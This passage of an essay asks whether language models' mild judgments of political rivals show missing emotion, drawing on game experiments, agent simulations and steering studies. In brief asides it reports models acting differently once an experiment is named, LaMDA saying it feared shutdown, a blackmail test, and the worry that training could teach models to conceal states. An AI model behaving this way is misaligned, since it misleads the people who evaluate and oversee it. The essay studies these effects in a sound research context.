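| Game | Player's party | People | Qwen with life stories | Qwen with short profiles |
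|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator, 2014 | Democrat | $0.66 | $0.72 | $1.66 |
| Dictator, 2014 | Republican | $0.65 | $0.73 | $0.26 |
| Dictator, 2019 | Democrat | $2.46 | $2.58 | $2.14 |
| Dictator, 2019 | Republican | $2.33 | $1.87 | $1.60 |
| Trust, 2015 (raffle tickets) | Democrat | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| Trust, 2015 (raffle tickets) | Republican | 1.22 | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| Trust, 2019 | Democrat | $2.11 | $2.14 | $1.51 |
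| Trust, 2019 | Republican | $1.76 | $1.38 | $0.65 |

When the model was given life stories, its simulated Democrats were about as partisan as real ones in every game, and its simulated Republicans were about a fifth less partisan than real ones in three of the four. When it was given short profiles, its Republicans were far too mild in every game, and its Democrats of 2014 were more than twice as partisan as the real ones. The model was the same throughout, so changing the amount of detail it was given about each character was enough to make it look mild or harsh.

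Besides using the life stories, the researchers took two steps to get this close match. They told the model what year it was, and they repeatedly reminded it of its character and discarded implausible answers. Without either step, the average gap for another model, Mistral Small, in the 2014 dictator game was only $0.33, compared with $0.67 for people. Adding only the year reduced the model's gap to $0.14, and adding both steps raised it to $0.72. A researcher who had used either of the first two setups could have reported that base models are much milder than people.

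The wording of the instructions also mattered. The human gap was much larger in 2019 than in 2014, and the later study's researchers attributed this to growing partisanship. Moon and colleagues mixed the years, instructions and participants of the two dictator studies, and estimated that the newer instructions alone widened the simulated gap by $1.18, while the change of year widened it by $0.40. The 2019 instructions ended by repeating the other person's party in capital letters. If people react in the same way, part of the apparent growth in hostility may come from how the instructions were written.

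Moon and colleagues argue that post-trained models would do worse at this, because post-training replaces the many voices in a base model with one helpful assistant and removes most of their unpleasant traits. But they didn't run any post-trained models on the games, using them only to help prepare and check the simulations. Their direct evidence is that post-trained models are worse than their base versions at predicting what people write on Reddit. That suggests post-trained models have lost some of the range of human expression, but it doesn't show that they would be less partisan with money.

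Lyman and colleagues used six open-weight models to simulate people's attitudes, comparing base models with post-trained ones. They found that neither kind was better for every purpose. For example, a base model may capture a wider range of views, while a post-trained one is better at following instructions. To isolate the effect of post-training on partisan gaps, researchers would have to run both versions of one model through the same games with the same life stories.

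The money games show that a system without a body can reproduce partisan gaps of about human size. The games had no recipient without a party label, so it's unclear how much of each gap was a penalty and how much was a bonus. The simulated players also had no real money to lose. And because the model was continuing the story of a party member, the results are weak evidence of how mild it would be when answering as itself.

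### When the model won't answer

A model can also look mild because it refuses to answer the questions on which it would have been most biased. Lyman and colleagues describe research in which GPT-4's refusals of political and sensitive requests depended on details about the user, including which sports team they supported.

Bose (2026) ran into this problem in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, which repeated classic psychology experiments on gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In one experiment, the model belonged to a minimal group and divided points between members of its own group and another. Some versions used Tajfel's groups, based on a preference for the painters Klee or Kandinsky, and others used groups with nonsense names, assigned by a coin flip. Bose also varied whether the prompt named the experiment and whether it gave the model a persona. The table shows how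 often the model refused.

| Groups | Prompt names the experiment? | No persona | Agreeable persona | Skeptical persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klee and Kandinsky | No | 14.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Klee and Kandinsky | Yes | 23.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Coin flip | No | 19.4% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Coin flip | Yes | 10.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

The model refused most often when it had no persona, which is the condition that matters most for the missing-emotion explanation. Giving it either persona nearly eliminated the refusals, perhaps because the task then looked like acting. Naming the experiment made refusals more common with the painters but less common with the coin flip.

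These differences can distort the measured bias. Bose scored favoritism as the in-group's points minus the out-group's, divided by the total, so 0 is an even split and 1 gives everything to the in-group. People scored about 0.35. Suppose a model refuses 24% of the time and averages 0.22 on the rest. If it would have split the points evenly in the cases it refused, its average across all cases would be 0.76 × 0.22, or about 0.17. If it would have given everything to its own group in those cases, the average would be 0.17 + 0.24 = 0.41. So we can't tell from the answers it gave whether the model is about half as biased as people or more biased than they are.

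Bose nearly missed the refusals because the software searched for phrases such as "I can't" with straight apostrophes, and the model wrote curly ones. The software recorded the refusals as badly formatted answers until he corrected this.

The same study found that a model may behave differently when told which experiment it is in. In a version of Asch's line-judging task, gpt-oss-120B never followed the majority's wrong answer when the prompt described an ordinary group task. When the prompt described the task as a replication of Asch's experiment, the model followed the majority 83% of the time, sometimes after stating the right answer. Two Llama models hardly changed. At least some models can therefore reproduce a famous human result because the prompt names the experiment, and an experimenter might mistake this for an effect of social pressure.

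### Free points, costly points and the behavior of others

Chen ran the largest study of how the task affects group bias, covering fifteen OpenAI models and three Claude models. She split eight agents, all running on the same model, into two groups with arbitrary names. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other, and kept a record of what everyone it dealt with had given and received. Each agent then made a series of separate decisions that differed in one respect, such as whether it could see the group labels or its record of the earlier rounds.

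Chen measured favoritism as the points an agent gave to the in-group member minus those it gave to the out-group member. The group label alone typically produced a gap of 6 to 9 points out of 10 when agents gave up nothing by giving, but the gap fell to about 2 when they could keep points for themselves.

A small change in wording caused part of this drop. The free version included a sentence telling agents that they would receive nothing either way. In tests on GPT-4.1 mini, deleting that sentence cut the share of decisions that gave everything to one side from more than half to a quarter. Chen suggests that a free choice encourages the model to act out its group membership. The points were imaginary in both versions, so the model had nothing to lose in either, and only the description of a loss changed.

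The drop also looks larger in points than as a share. In the free version, a difference of 6.2 points means GPT-4.1 mini gave 8.1 points to its own side and 1.9 to the other, so its own side got 81%. When it could keep points, it kept about four and favored its own side by about 2.6, or roughly 4.3 points against 1.7. Its own side still got about 72% of what it gave away. Being able to keep points made the model less generous to both sides, which left less room for a difference between them.

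When agents had to give from their own points, how they had seen others behave mattered most. Adding the record of earlier rounds raised favoritism by about 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models, and the effect extended to strangers with the same labels. Some of this increase also reflects greater generosity, since most models kept fewer points when they could see the record.

Chen then replaced the real records with scripted ones. In one script, each group favored its own members. In another, everyone split the points evenly, and in a third, the agent's own group favored the other group. These are the results for six of the models. The last three columns show costly decisions made without visible labels, though agents could still recognize individuals by name.

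| Model | Label alone, giving is free | Label alone, giving is costly | Each group favored itself | Everyone split evenly | Own group favored the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.2 | 1.8 | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 |
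| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 |

Generosity can't explain these results, because the favoritism almost disappeared under one script and reversed under another. Every model Chen tested favored the other side after seeing its own group do so. She concludes that the agents had no fixed loyalty and were conforming to the behavior they observed.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 look perfectly fair in the columns for labels alone, and they stayed fair through ten rounds of real play. But the scripts show that this fairness partly sustained itself. Each agent began by splitting the points evenly, so they all saw even splits and kept making them. When Chen gave them a record of groups favoring themselves, they showed strong favoritism too. In a test of only their default behavior, the lack of bias might have looked like a lack of hostile feeling.

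Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, copied generosity toward the other group but barely copied favoritism toward its own. Chen describes this as a built-in reluctance to favor its own side. Post-training is a plausible source, though she didn't compare the model with its base version.

An agent's knowledge of individuals could also override group membership. In another script, each group favored its own members, but one in-group member had been stingy to the agent and one out-group member had been generous. Eleven of the fifteen OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest favored their own group.

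One of Chen's results fits the missing-emotion explanation better. For five rounds, the other group excluded the agents' group, blamed it and took its points. Intergroup emotions theory would predict anger and a larger gap between the groups, but the attacks had no general effect on favoritism. Favoritism rose by 2.4 points in GPT-4o, fell by 2.0 in GPT-5.1 and varied in the other models. However, some models were already giving the other group almost nothing, so they had little room to become harsher. Many agents also paid to leave for a neutral third group when they had the chance, including all those running on GPT-4o and GPT-6 Astra. So the agents did react to the attacks, but often by leaving instead of retaliating, as people who feel threatened and weak may also do.

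The size of these effects also depends on wording. Calling the groups "teams" pushed the free-giving bias of GPT-5.6 Terra to the maximum of ten points, and rewriting the prompt in plain prose eliminated the effect of observed behavior in GPT-4.1 mini. That effect persisted in nine stronger models under every rewording. Chen's study had no human participants, so it can't show whether any of these models is milder than people. It does show that a comparison would be unfair if the models divided free points and the people divided their own money.

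### Discrimination without harsh words

Most of the measures so far test for a harsh judgment or an unequal division. Lee (2026), in *Human-like in-group bias in instruction-tuned language model agents*, found that models can disadvantage an out-group without saying anything unkind about it. He ran 20 simulations with each of six small post-trained models. Each simulation had 20 agents in two arbitrary groups, Kappa and Tilon. On each of 500 turns, one agent met another at random and chose whether to compliment it, cooperate with it, offer it an alliance, do nothing much, gossip about it or criticize it. Fixed rules turned these actions into trust scores from 0 to 1, which agents could see on later turns.

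When the agents couldn't see group labels, they trusted both groups equally. When they could, all six models began to favor their own group, but none criticized or gossiped more than before. Instead, they directed more of their kindness to their own group. Agents running on Llama complimented in-group members about 12 percentage points more often than out-group members, and responded neutrally to out-group members more often. Agents running on Qwen3 responded neutrally to out-group members 30 points more often than to in-group members.

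Counting the compliments and criticisms the agents gave would miss this, because the totals can stay the same while the recipients change. Toxicity scores, such as those Wang and colleagues used on Reddit comments, have the same limitation. They can detect an insult to a Republican, but not the lack of a compliment that the same person would have received as a Democrat.

Lee attributes the bias to favoritism, but the results for one model, Falcon, look more like an out-group penalty. With labels hidden, the average trust score was 0.671, which can serve as a baseline. With labels visible, trust was 0.670 within groups and 0.624 between them. The in-group bonus was therefore about zero, while the out-group penalty was 0.047 and consisted entirely of agents showing less warmth to the other group.

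The effects were small in absolute terms. The largest final difference in trust, for Qwen3, was 0.10, less than the 0.15 that a single compliment added. The difference was still growing after 500 turns, but the simulation's rules contributed to this growth, because kindness raised an agent's trust in the giver and agents could see their past trust scores when choosing what to do next. The models had between 7 and 12 billion parameters, and Lee notes that the more extensive post-training of the strongest models might suppress the effect or change its form.

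He also had the models record their reasons. They mentioned the groups in 7% to 31% of their explanations when the labels were visible, and almost never when the labels were hidden. So someone who read the reasoning could sometimes have seen the bias. People can discriminate by withholding warmth too, and Mackie and Smith think that much human bias works this way. A fair comparison between people and models would have to count withheld kindness as well as expressed hostility.

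### Can a missing body explain differences between models?

None of the language models in these experiments has a body, so lacking one can't explain why their bias ranges from none to almost the maximum. For example, it can't explain why a base model is more hostile than its post-trained version, why GPT-5.6 Terra takes sides and GPT-6 Astra doesn't, or why Astra starts taking sides after watching others do it. Training, the task and observed behavior do differ in these comparisons.

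All the models lack a body, so this can't explain why some are more biased than others, but it could still keep every model's bias below the human level. If it did, base models should fall below that level too. But on the "They are" test, most had about as much bias as human web text, and with life stories they came close to several human gaps in the money games. Evidently, a system without a body can pick up group bias from human writing.

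The hostility in base models may well come from human anger, since these models reproduce what angry people wrote. A defender of the missing-emotion explanation can point this out, but it weakens the explanation for mild models. If a model can copy angry people's hostility without being angry, its own lack of anger doesn't explain why it judges out-groups mildly. Something else must determine whether the copied hostility appears in its judgments.

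The same reasoning applies to felt emotion if no current model feels anything, since that would also be constant across models. It doesn't apply to functional emotion, which post-training can change and which may differ between tasks. To test whether a smaller penalty comes from a learned rule or from a weaker anger-like state, researchers could post-train two copies of one base model, teaching only one to treat political parties evenly, and measure the out-group penalty and the activity of the "angry" vector in each. If the even-handed copy had a smaller penalty but just as much vector activity, a learned rule would be the more likely explanation. If both fell, the researchers would still need to restore the vector's activity by steering and see whether the penalty came back.

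## Can a difference in behaviour show that emotion is absent?

If a well-designed experiment showed that a language model judges rivals more mildly than people do, concluding that the model lacks emotion would mean inferring a missing cause from a missing effect. Such inferences are often right. If a kitchen doesn't smell of coffee, probably nobody has made any, because fresh coffee nearly always smells and little hides the smell. It is much less clear that emotion nearly always makes a judge harsh, or that nothing hides its effects.

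### Inferring a cause from its effect

A neuroscientist makes a similar inference when they find that a brain region is active while people punish cheats, and conclude that punishing cheats is rewarding because the same region was active in studies of reward. Russell Poldrack calls this reverse inference in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006). The inference is logically invalid. In the same way, a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, because someone may have washed a car.

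Poldrack accepts some reverse inference, depending on how selective the effect is, meaning how much more often it occurs with the supposed cause than without it. His example is Broca's area, a brain region associated with language. In a database of brain-scanning studies, the region was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of 2,353 that didn't (8%). Activity was about 2.3 times as common with language as without it. Someone who began with even odds that a task involved language should be 69% confident that it did after seeing the region active.

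The ratio of 2.3 is a Bayes factor, which measures how strongly evidence favors one hypothesis over another. By a common convention, a factor between 1 and 3 counts as weak evidence, between 3 and 10 as moderate, and above 10 as strong.

Poldrack doesn't calculate how much evidence finding *no* activity provides, but the same counts can be used to do so. The region was inactive in 81% of the language comparisons and 92% of the others. Inactivity should therefore lower someone's confidence that a task involves language only from 50% to about 47%, because the region is usually inactive during language tasks too. Inferring a lack of emotion from a lack of hostility is the same kind of inference, so it is strong only if a judge with emotions would almost always be hostile. Poldrack points out that inferences from behaviour have the same limits as inferences from brain scans.

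### Mild judges who aren't emotionless

A judge who fines Democrats and Republicans equally may not care about politics, or may despise one of the parties but follow a table of fixed fines. The fines are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them how the judge feels.

The philosopher Ned Block gives an extreme example of this in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagines programmers listing every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side replies sensibly. The list would be enormous but finite. When someone types a sentence, a machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line. The machine could reply sensibly throughout any hour-long conversation, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

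Nobody could build this machine, but it still illustrates that even a complete record of what a system would say can leave open how the system works. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply, argues that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner processes, shows it to be unintelligent. If that is right, a very broad sample of behavior might be enough to identify what lies behind it, but a score of 45 out of 100 for a dishonest senator is not a broad sample.

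An emotion can also be present and suppressed. Block recounts Hilary Putnam's thought experiment about "super-super-spartans", people who feel pain but have no disposition to show it. He also makes a more ordinary point, that what a desire makes someone do depends on her other beliefs and desires. Someone who wants an ice cream won't reach for one if she thinks it is a tube of axle grease, or that accepting it would put her in debt to someone she dislikes. Likewise, anger at a rival party makes a person harsh only if nothing else, such as a commitment to fairness, prevents it.

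Sofroniew and colleagues found a pattern in Claude's activity that corresponds to a character staying outwardly calm when they would normally show anger. So the model at least represents hidden anger differently from an absence of anger. The researchers also warn that training a model not to express negative emotions could leave the underlying states in place and teach the model to conceal them. They haven't shown that this happens, but if it did, the model would be mild because something kept its anger from affecting its judgments, and the missing-emotion explanation would be wrong.

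Alternatively, the model may have the emotion in an unfamiliar form. Block would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours. Goldenberg and Gross similarly argue that a group under threat can have a collective fear, in which the group's attention narrows to the threat and its decisions speed up, although no single body contains that fear. A model's version of anger might make it refuse to continue, or be more suspicious of the senator's excuses, without changing its rating. In Chen's experiment with arbitrary groups, many agents responded to attacks by paying to leave.

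The model might also have a different but related emotion. Zare distinguishes anger, which is about a slight to oneself, from indignation, which is about the violation of a norm. A model with something like indignation but nothing like anger on behalf of a group would punish cheats severely and treat both groups alike. That would fit both the harsh punishments in the fairness games and the small out-group penalties elsewhere, although the experiments mostly used different models. Such a model would appear to lack emotion if an experimenter measured only the out-group penalty.

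### The gaming problem

Signs of emotion can also appear without the emotion. In 2022 the engineer Blake Lemoine leaked his conversations with LaMDA, a Google language model, which had written that it was deeply afraid of being turned off. From a person, those words would be good evidence of fear. But LaMDA had learned from a vast amount of human writing, including descriptions of fear that other people had found convincing, so it could have produced the same words without any fear.

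A system that learns from human data can reproduce the signs that persuade people it has feelings, whether or not it has any, and without intending to deceive. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews call this the gaming problem. It also applies to facial expressions. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient that grimaces when a trainee doctor presses too hard. The robot only registers the pressure and displays a matching expression, so its grimace isn't evidence of pain.

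Birch and Andrews are writing about felt emotion, but the same problem arises with partisan anger. When a base model continues a sentence about Republicans with a furious tirade, the anger may belong entirely to the people whose writing it learned from. Block gives a useful comparison, in which a man plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He appears to play brilliantly, but the skill belongs to the grandmasters.

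*On Birch's "AI Consciousness"*, a reply to a later essay by Birch, accepts that gaming threatens the value of behavioral evidence but offers hope of a solution that preserves it. One conceivable approach is to train a model on text with no trace of anger and see whether insults still make it harsher. But anger affects how people write about nearly everything, so it would be very hard to remove from the text.

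An octopus that tends a wound isn't copying human descriptions of pain. With animals, Birch and Andrews worry more that we will overlook signs of feeling in a creature very unlike us. Language models could mislead us in either direction. They have learned from human descriptions of emotion, so they may imitate signs of it without feeling it. They are also about as unlike us as an octopus is, so we may miss real signs of feeling.

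Babic and Wilson (2026) propose in *The Problem of Other AI Minds* that similar behaviour is evidence of a similar mind only if it plausibly has the same cause. If a hidden puppeteer were moving someone's arms, the movements would not be evidence of that person's feelings. They mention that OpenAI's o3 model used a "yap score" to limit its wordiness. A person who says little may be shy, but we shouldn't infer shyness from o3's short answers, because the yap score accounts for them. The same caution applies to a chatbot's even-handedness about politics, because developers train for that too.

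### How much should mildness change anyone's mind?

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the evidence is. Suppose someone is 80% confident that any given model lacks functional emotion. Out of 1,000 models, she expects 800 without it and 200 with it. Developers have trained those 200 to be even-handed. She thinks a model without emotion has a 0.6 probability of judging rivals mildly, and a model with both emotion and the training has a 0.5 probability of doing so.

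She should then expect 480 mild models without emotion and 100 with it. If she observes that a model is mild, the probability that it lacks emotion is 480 ÷ 580, or about 83%, which is only three percentage points higher than before.

The same calculation works with odds:

odds after = odds before × P(mild | no emotion) ÷ P(mild | emotion)

Her odds start at 4 to 1 and rise to 4.8 to 1, because the Bayes factor is 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2. She had nearly all of her final confidence before she saw any judgments. Someone who started at 50% would end at only 55%.

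Changing the assumptions changes how much she learns:

| Probability of mildness without emotion | Probability of mildness with emotion | Bayes factor | Confidence, starting from 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 83% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 | 89% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 92% |
| 0.6 | 0.05 | 12 | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 77% |

Mildness towards out-groups is strong evidence that a model lacks emotion only if a model with emotion would hardly ever be mild. If half the models with emotion were mild, the evidence would be weak even if every model without emotion were mild too. A model with emotion might hardly ever be mild if it had a clear party loyalty and no training in even-handedness, but few of the models that people call mild fit this description.

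In the last row, mildness is slight evidence against a lack of emotion. This could happen if the missing emotions include those that restrain people from punishing, as in the patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

If ten mild models were independent observations, each with a Bayes factor of 1.2, together they would raise the odds by a factor of about 6 and her confidence to 96%. But if similar training made all of them mild, the tenth model would add almost nothing to the evidence from the first.

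### Is unlike behavior equally weak evidence?

If human-like behaviour is weak evidence that a model has emotion, then behaviour unlike a human's seems to be weak evidence that it doesn't. Training on human text can produce the signs of emotion without the emotion, and training in even-handedness can remove the signs without removing the emotion. Babic and Wilson consider several ways of showing that another being is conscious, and argue similarly that if none of them shows that an AI system is conscious, it doesn't follow that the system isn't.

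Reverse inference is invalid, but a defender of the missing-emotion explanation can make a valid argument instead: if the model were angry, it would be harsh; it isn't harsh; so it isn't angry. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the claim that anger would have made the model harsh.

The defender can add that copying people makes a model look more emotional. A model trained on millions of angry posts could judge out-groups harshly by imitation, even if it isn't angry. If it judges them mildly anyway, neither imitation nor anger has made it harsh. Its mildness is therefore better evidence about whether it is angry than harshness would be, just as a habitual flatterer's criticism is better evidence of his opinion than his usual praise.

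Suppose that copying alone makes a model harsh 90% of the time, that anger alone does the same, and that the two work independently. A model without anger is then mild 10% of the time, when copying fails, and a model with anger is mild 1% of the time, when both fail. Now suppose instead that developers have trained the model to be even-handed, and that this training blocks harsh judgments half the time, whatever their source.

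| Observation | Probability without anger | Probability with anger | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such training, mild | 10% | 1% | 10 against anger |
| No such training, harsh | 90% | 99% | 1.1 for anger |
| Even-handed training, mild | 55% | 50.5% | 1.1 against anger |
| Even-handed training, harsh | 45% | 49.5% | 1.1 for anger |

Mildness is moderate to strong evidence against anger in a model without the training, but almost no evidence in a model with it. Harshness is almost no evidence of anger in either case.

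So the defender is right in principle about models that nobody has trained to be even-handed. But those are mainly base models, and most of the base models that Hu and colleagues tested produced text about as hostile to "them" as human web text is. The models that judge out-groups mildly have usually been trained to be even-handed, and that training weakens the inference from mildness to a lack of emotion.

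The calculation also assumes that copying and anger work independently. If a model copies angry people through a learned anger-like state, the two will tend to fail together. Mildness would then be good evidence that this state was inactive, but it would not show whether the model lacked the state or something had kept it inactive.

### An experiment on the cause

To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to change the suspected cause and see whether the out-group penalty changes with it, rather than collect more observations of mild judgments. They would need an open-weight model, so that they could measure and alter its internal activity, and it would have to come in both a base and a post-trained version.

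Both versions could judge the senator who charged family holidays to his office budget, rating him from 0 to 100 and choosing a fine. The researchers would vary:

- the senator's party, which would be the rival party, the model's own or unstated;
- the model's side, which would be none or a party role with a detailed life story;
- the threat, with the senator's party either about to take control of the Senate or certain to lose;
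- the model's anger-like activity, which they would leave alone, raise or lower.

People would judge the same stories, since otherwise nobody would know how large a difference there was to explain.

The out-group penalty is the gap between the unlabelled senator's score and the rival's. Suppose that steering toward anger lowers the unlabelled senator's score from 50 to 30 and the rival's from 45 to 25. The model has become much harsher, but its out-group penalty is still 5 points. Steering studies without an unlabelled actor can't distinguish this general harshness from a larger out-group penalty.

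The strength of steering also matters. In the blackmail test by Sofroniew and colleagues, steering toward anger had its largest effect at a strength of only 2.5% of the model's typical activity. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, steering toward anger produced garbled profanity. Passing through a neutral state first made the words better formed, but readers still found the text incoherent. It would be safer to raise the activity only to a level that the model reaches without steering, such as when it continues a furious partisan's post.

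The researchers could then test whether the anger-like state mediates the penalty, meaning that the party label changes the state and the state changes the rating. They would show the model the rival senator but hold its anger-like activity at the level it had for the unlabelled one. Suppose the base model's penalty then falls from 12 points to 6. Some of that drop might come from simply disturbing the model, so they would also test a random change of the same size. If the random change lowers the penalty from 12 to 11, about 5 of the 12 points depended on the anger-like state.

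Khan and colleagues, who used this kind of control, caution that two changes of equal size can still have different effects later in the network. The researchers should therefore also try a direction for sadness and one for "someone has broken a rule". Doing so would help answer Peiris's suggestion that emotion vectors really represent situations.

Adding anger shows only that anger can make a model harsher. Testing whether missing emotion explains the milder judgements requires results from both the mild and harsh versions. If it does, restoring the anger-related activity in the mild version should increase its penalty, and removing that activity from the harsh version should reduce its penalty.

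These are the predictions of four hypotheses about a mild post-trained model:

| Hypothesis | Anger-like activity toward rivals | Effect of raising it to a natural level | Base version | Threat to the model's assigned party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The anger-like state is missing or weak | Low, even with a party role | Penalty grows toward the human level | More activity, and a larger penalty that shrinks without it | Little effect on activity or penalty |
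| Training blocks the state's effect | As high as in the base version | Penalty hardly grows | Similar activity, larger penalty | Activity rises, penalty hardly does |
| The model has no side | Low until it has a party role | All senators fare worse, so the penalty stays about the same | Also mild without a party role | Both rise |
| The penalty comes from learned associations, which training has weakened | Unrelated to the penalty | All senators fare worse, so the penalty stays about the same | Larger penalty, even without the activity | Penalty may rise without the activity |

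More than one of these could be partly true. Training might weaken the anger-like state and also block some of what remains. Restoring the activity would then close only part of the gap between the two versions, and the size of that part would show how much of the mildness the weakened state explains.

One technical difficulty is that the direction for "anger" may differ between the base and post-trained versions of a model. Sofroniew and colleagues used the same vectors for both versions, assuming that the vectors kept their meaning. Researchers could check this by deriving the direction separately in each version and repeating the test with both directions.

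### Which parts have researchers tried?

Nobody seems to have run the whole experiment, but several studies contain parts of it. In their simulated town, Abdurahman and colleagues varied the threat from a rival group and, separately, steered a model along a hostility direction. The steering test used 20 new scenarios, with ten responses per scenario in each condition, and none of the prompts contained the threat statements. The results therefore don't show that threat works *through* that direction. Showing that would require blocking the direction while the threat was present.

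Sofroniew and colleagues compared emotion vectors in a base and a post-trained model, but their prompts were about things like flattery and being shut down, not political rivals. Tam compared two versions of Llama on politics, but looked for a partisan direction rather than an emotional one.

*Social Priors* (2026) comes closest to a test of mediation. The researchers tested whether emotion representations accounted for differences in trust and cooperation between prosocial and antisocial versions of a model. They took emotion directions from the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, combined those for anger, disgust, fear and sadness into one negative direction, and steered the models' activity along it. One unit of steering moved the activity by about 1.9 times the natural difference between the two versions, so steering that looks modest can take a model well outside its usual range.

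To tell us about partisanship, this design would need to measure how a model judges a rival instead of whether it trusts a partner. It would also need to separate the emotions mixed in the combined direction, because theories of partisanship distinguish them. In affective intelligence theory, anger and anxiety have opposite effects, so changing both at once could hide the effect of each.

### Why the result would not be about feeling

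The best result for the missing-emotion explanation would be that the post-trained model had almost no anger-like activity toward rivals, and that restoring this activity made the model penalise them as much as people do. This would show that the model had lacked a state with some of anger's effects, but not that it had lacked a feeling or now had one.

The experiment measures what causes a state and what the state does, so a felt state and an unfelt state with the same causes and effects would give the same results in every condition. Zare says explicitly that intervening on a state can reveal its causal role but doesn't establish that the system experiences anything.

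A negative result would be limited in the same way. Some philosophers think a state can't be felt anger unless it has anger's usual causes and effects, and they could take the absence of any anger-like state as evidence that the model feels no anger at rivals. Others would point to Putnam's imagined spartans, who feel pain but show none of its usual outward effects. Babic and Wilson doubt that anyone will ever identify a necessary condition for consciousness beyond what a being finds by introspection. If they are right, we could not prove that a model lacks a feeling by showing which functions it lacks.
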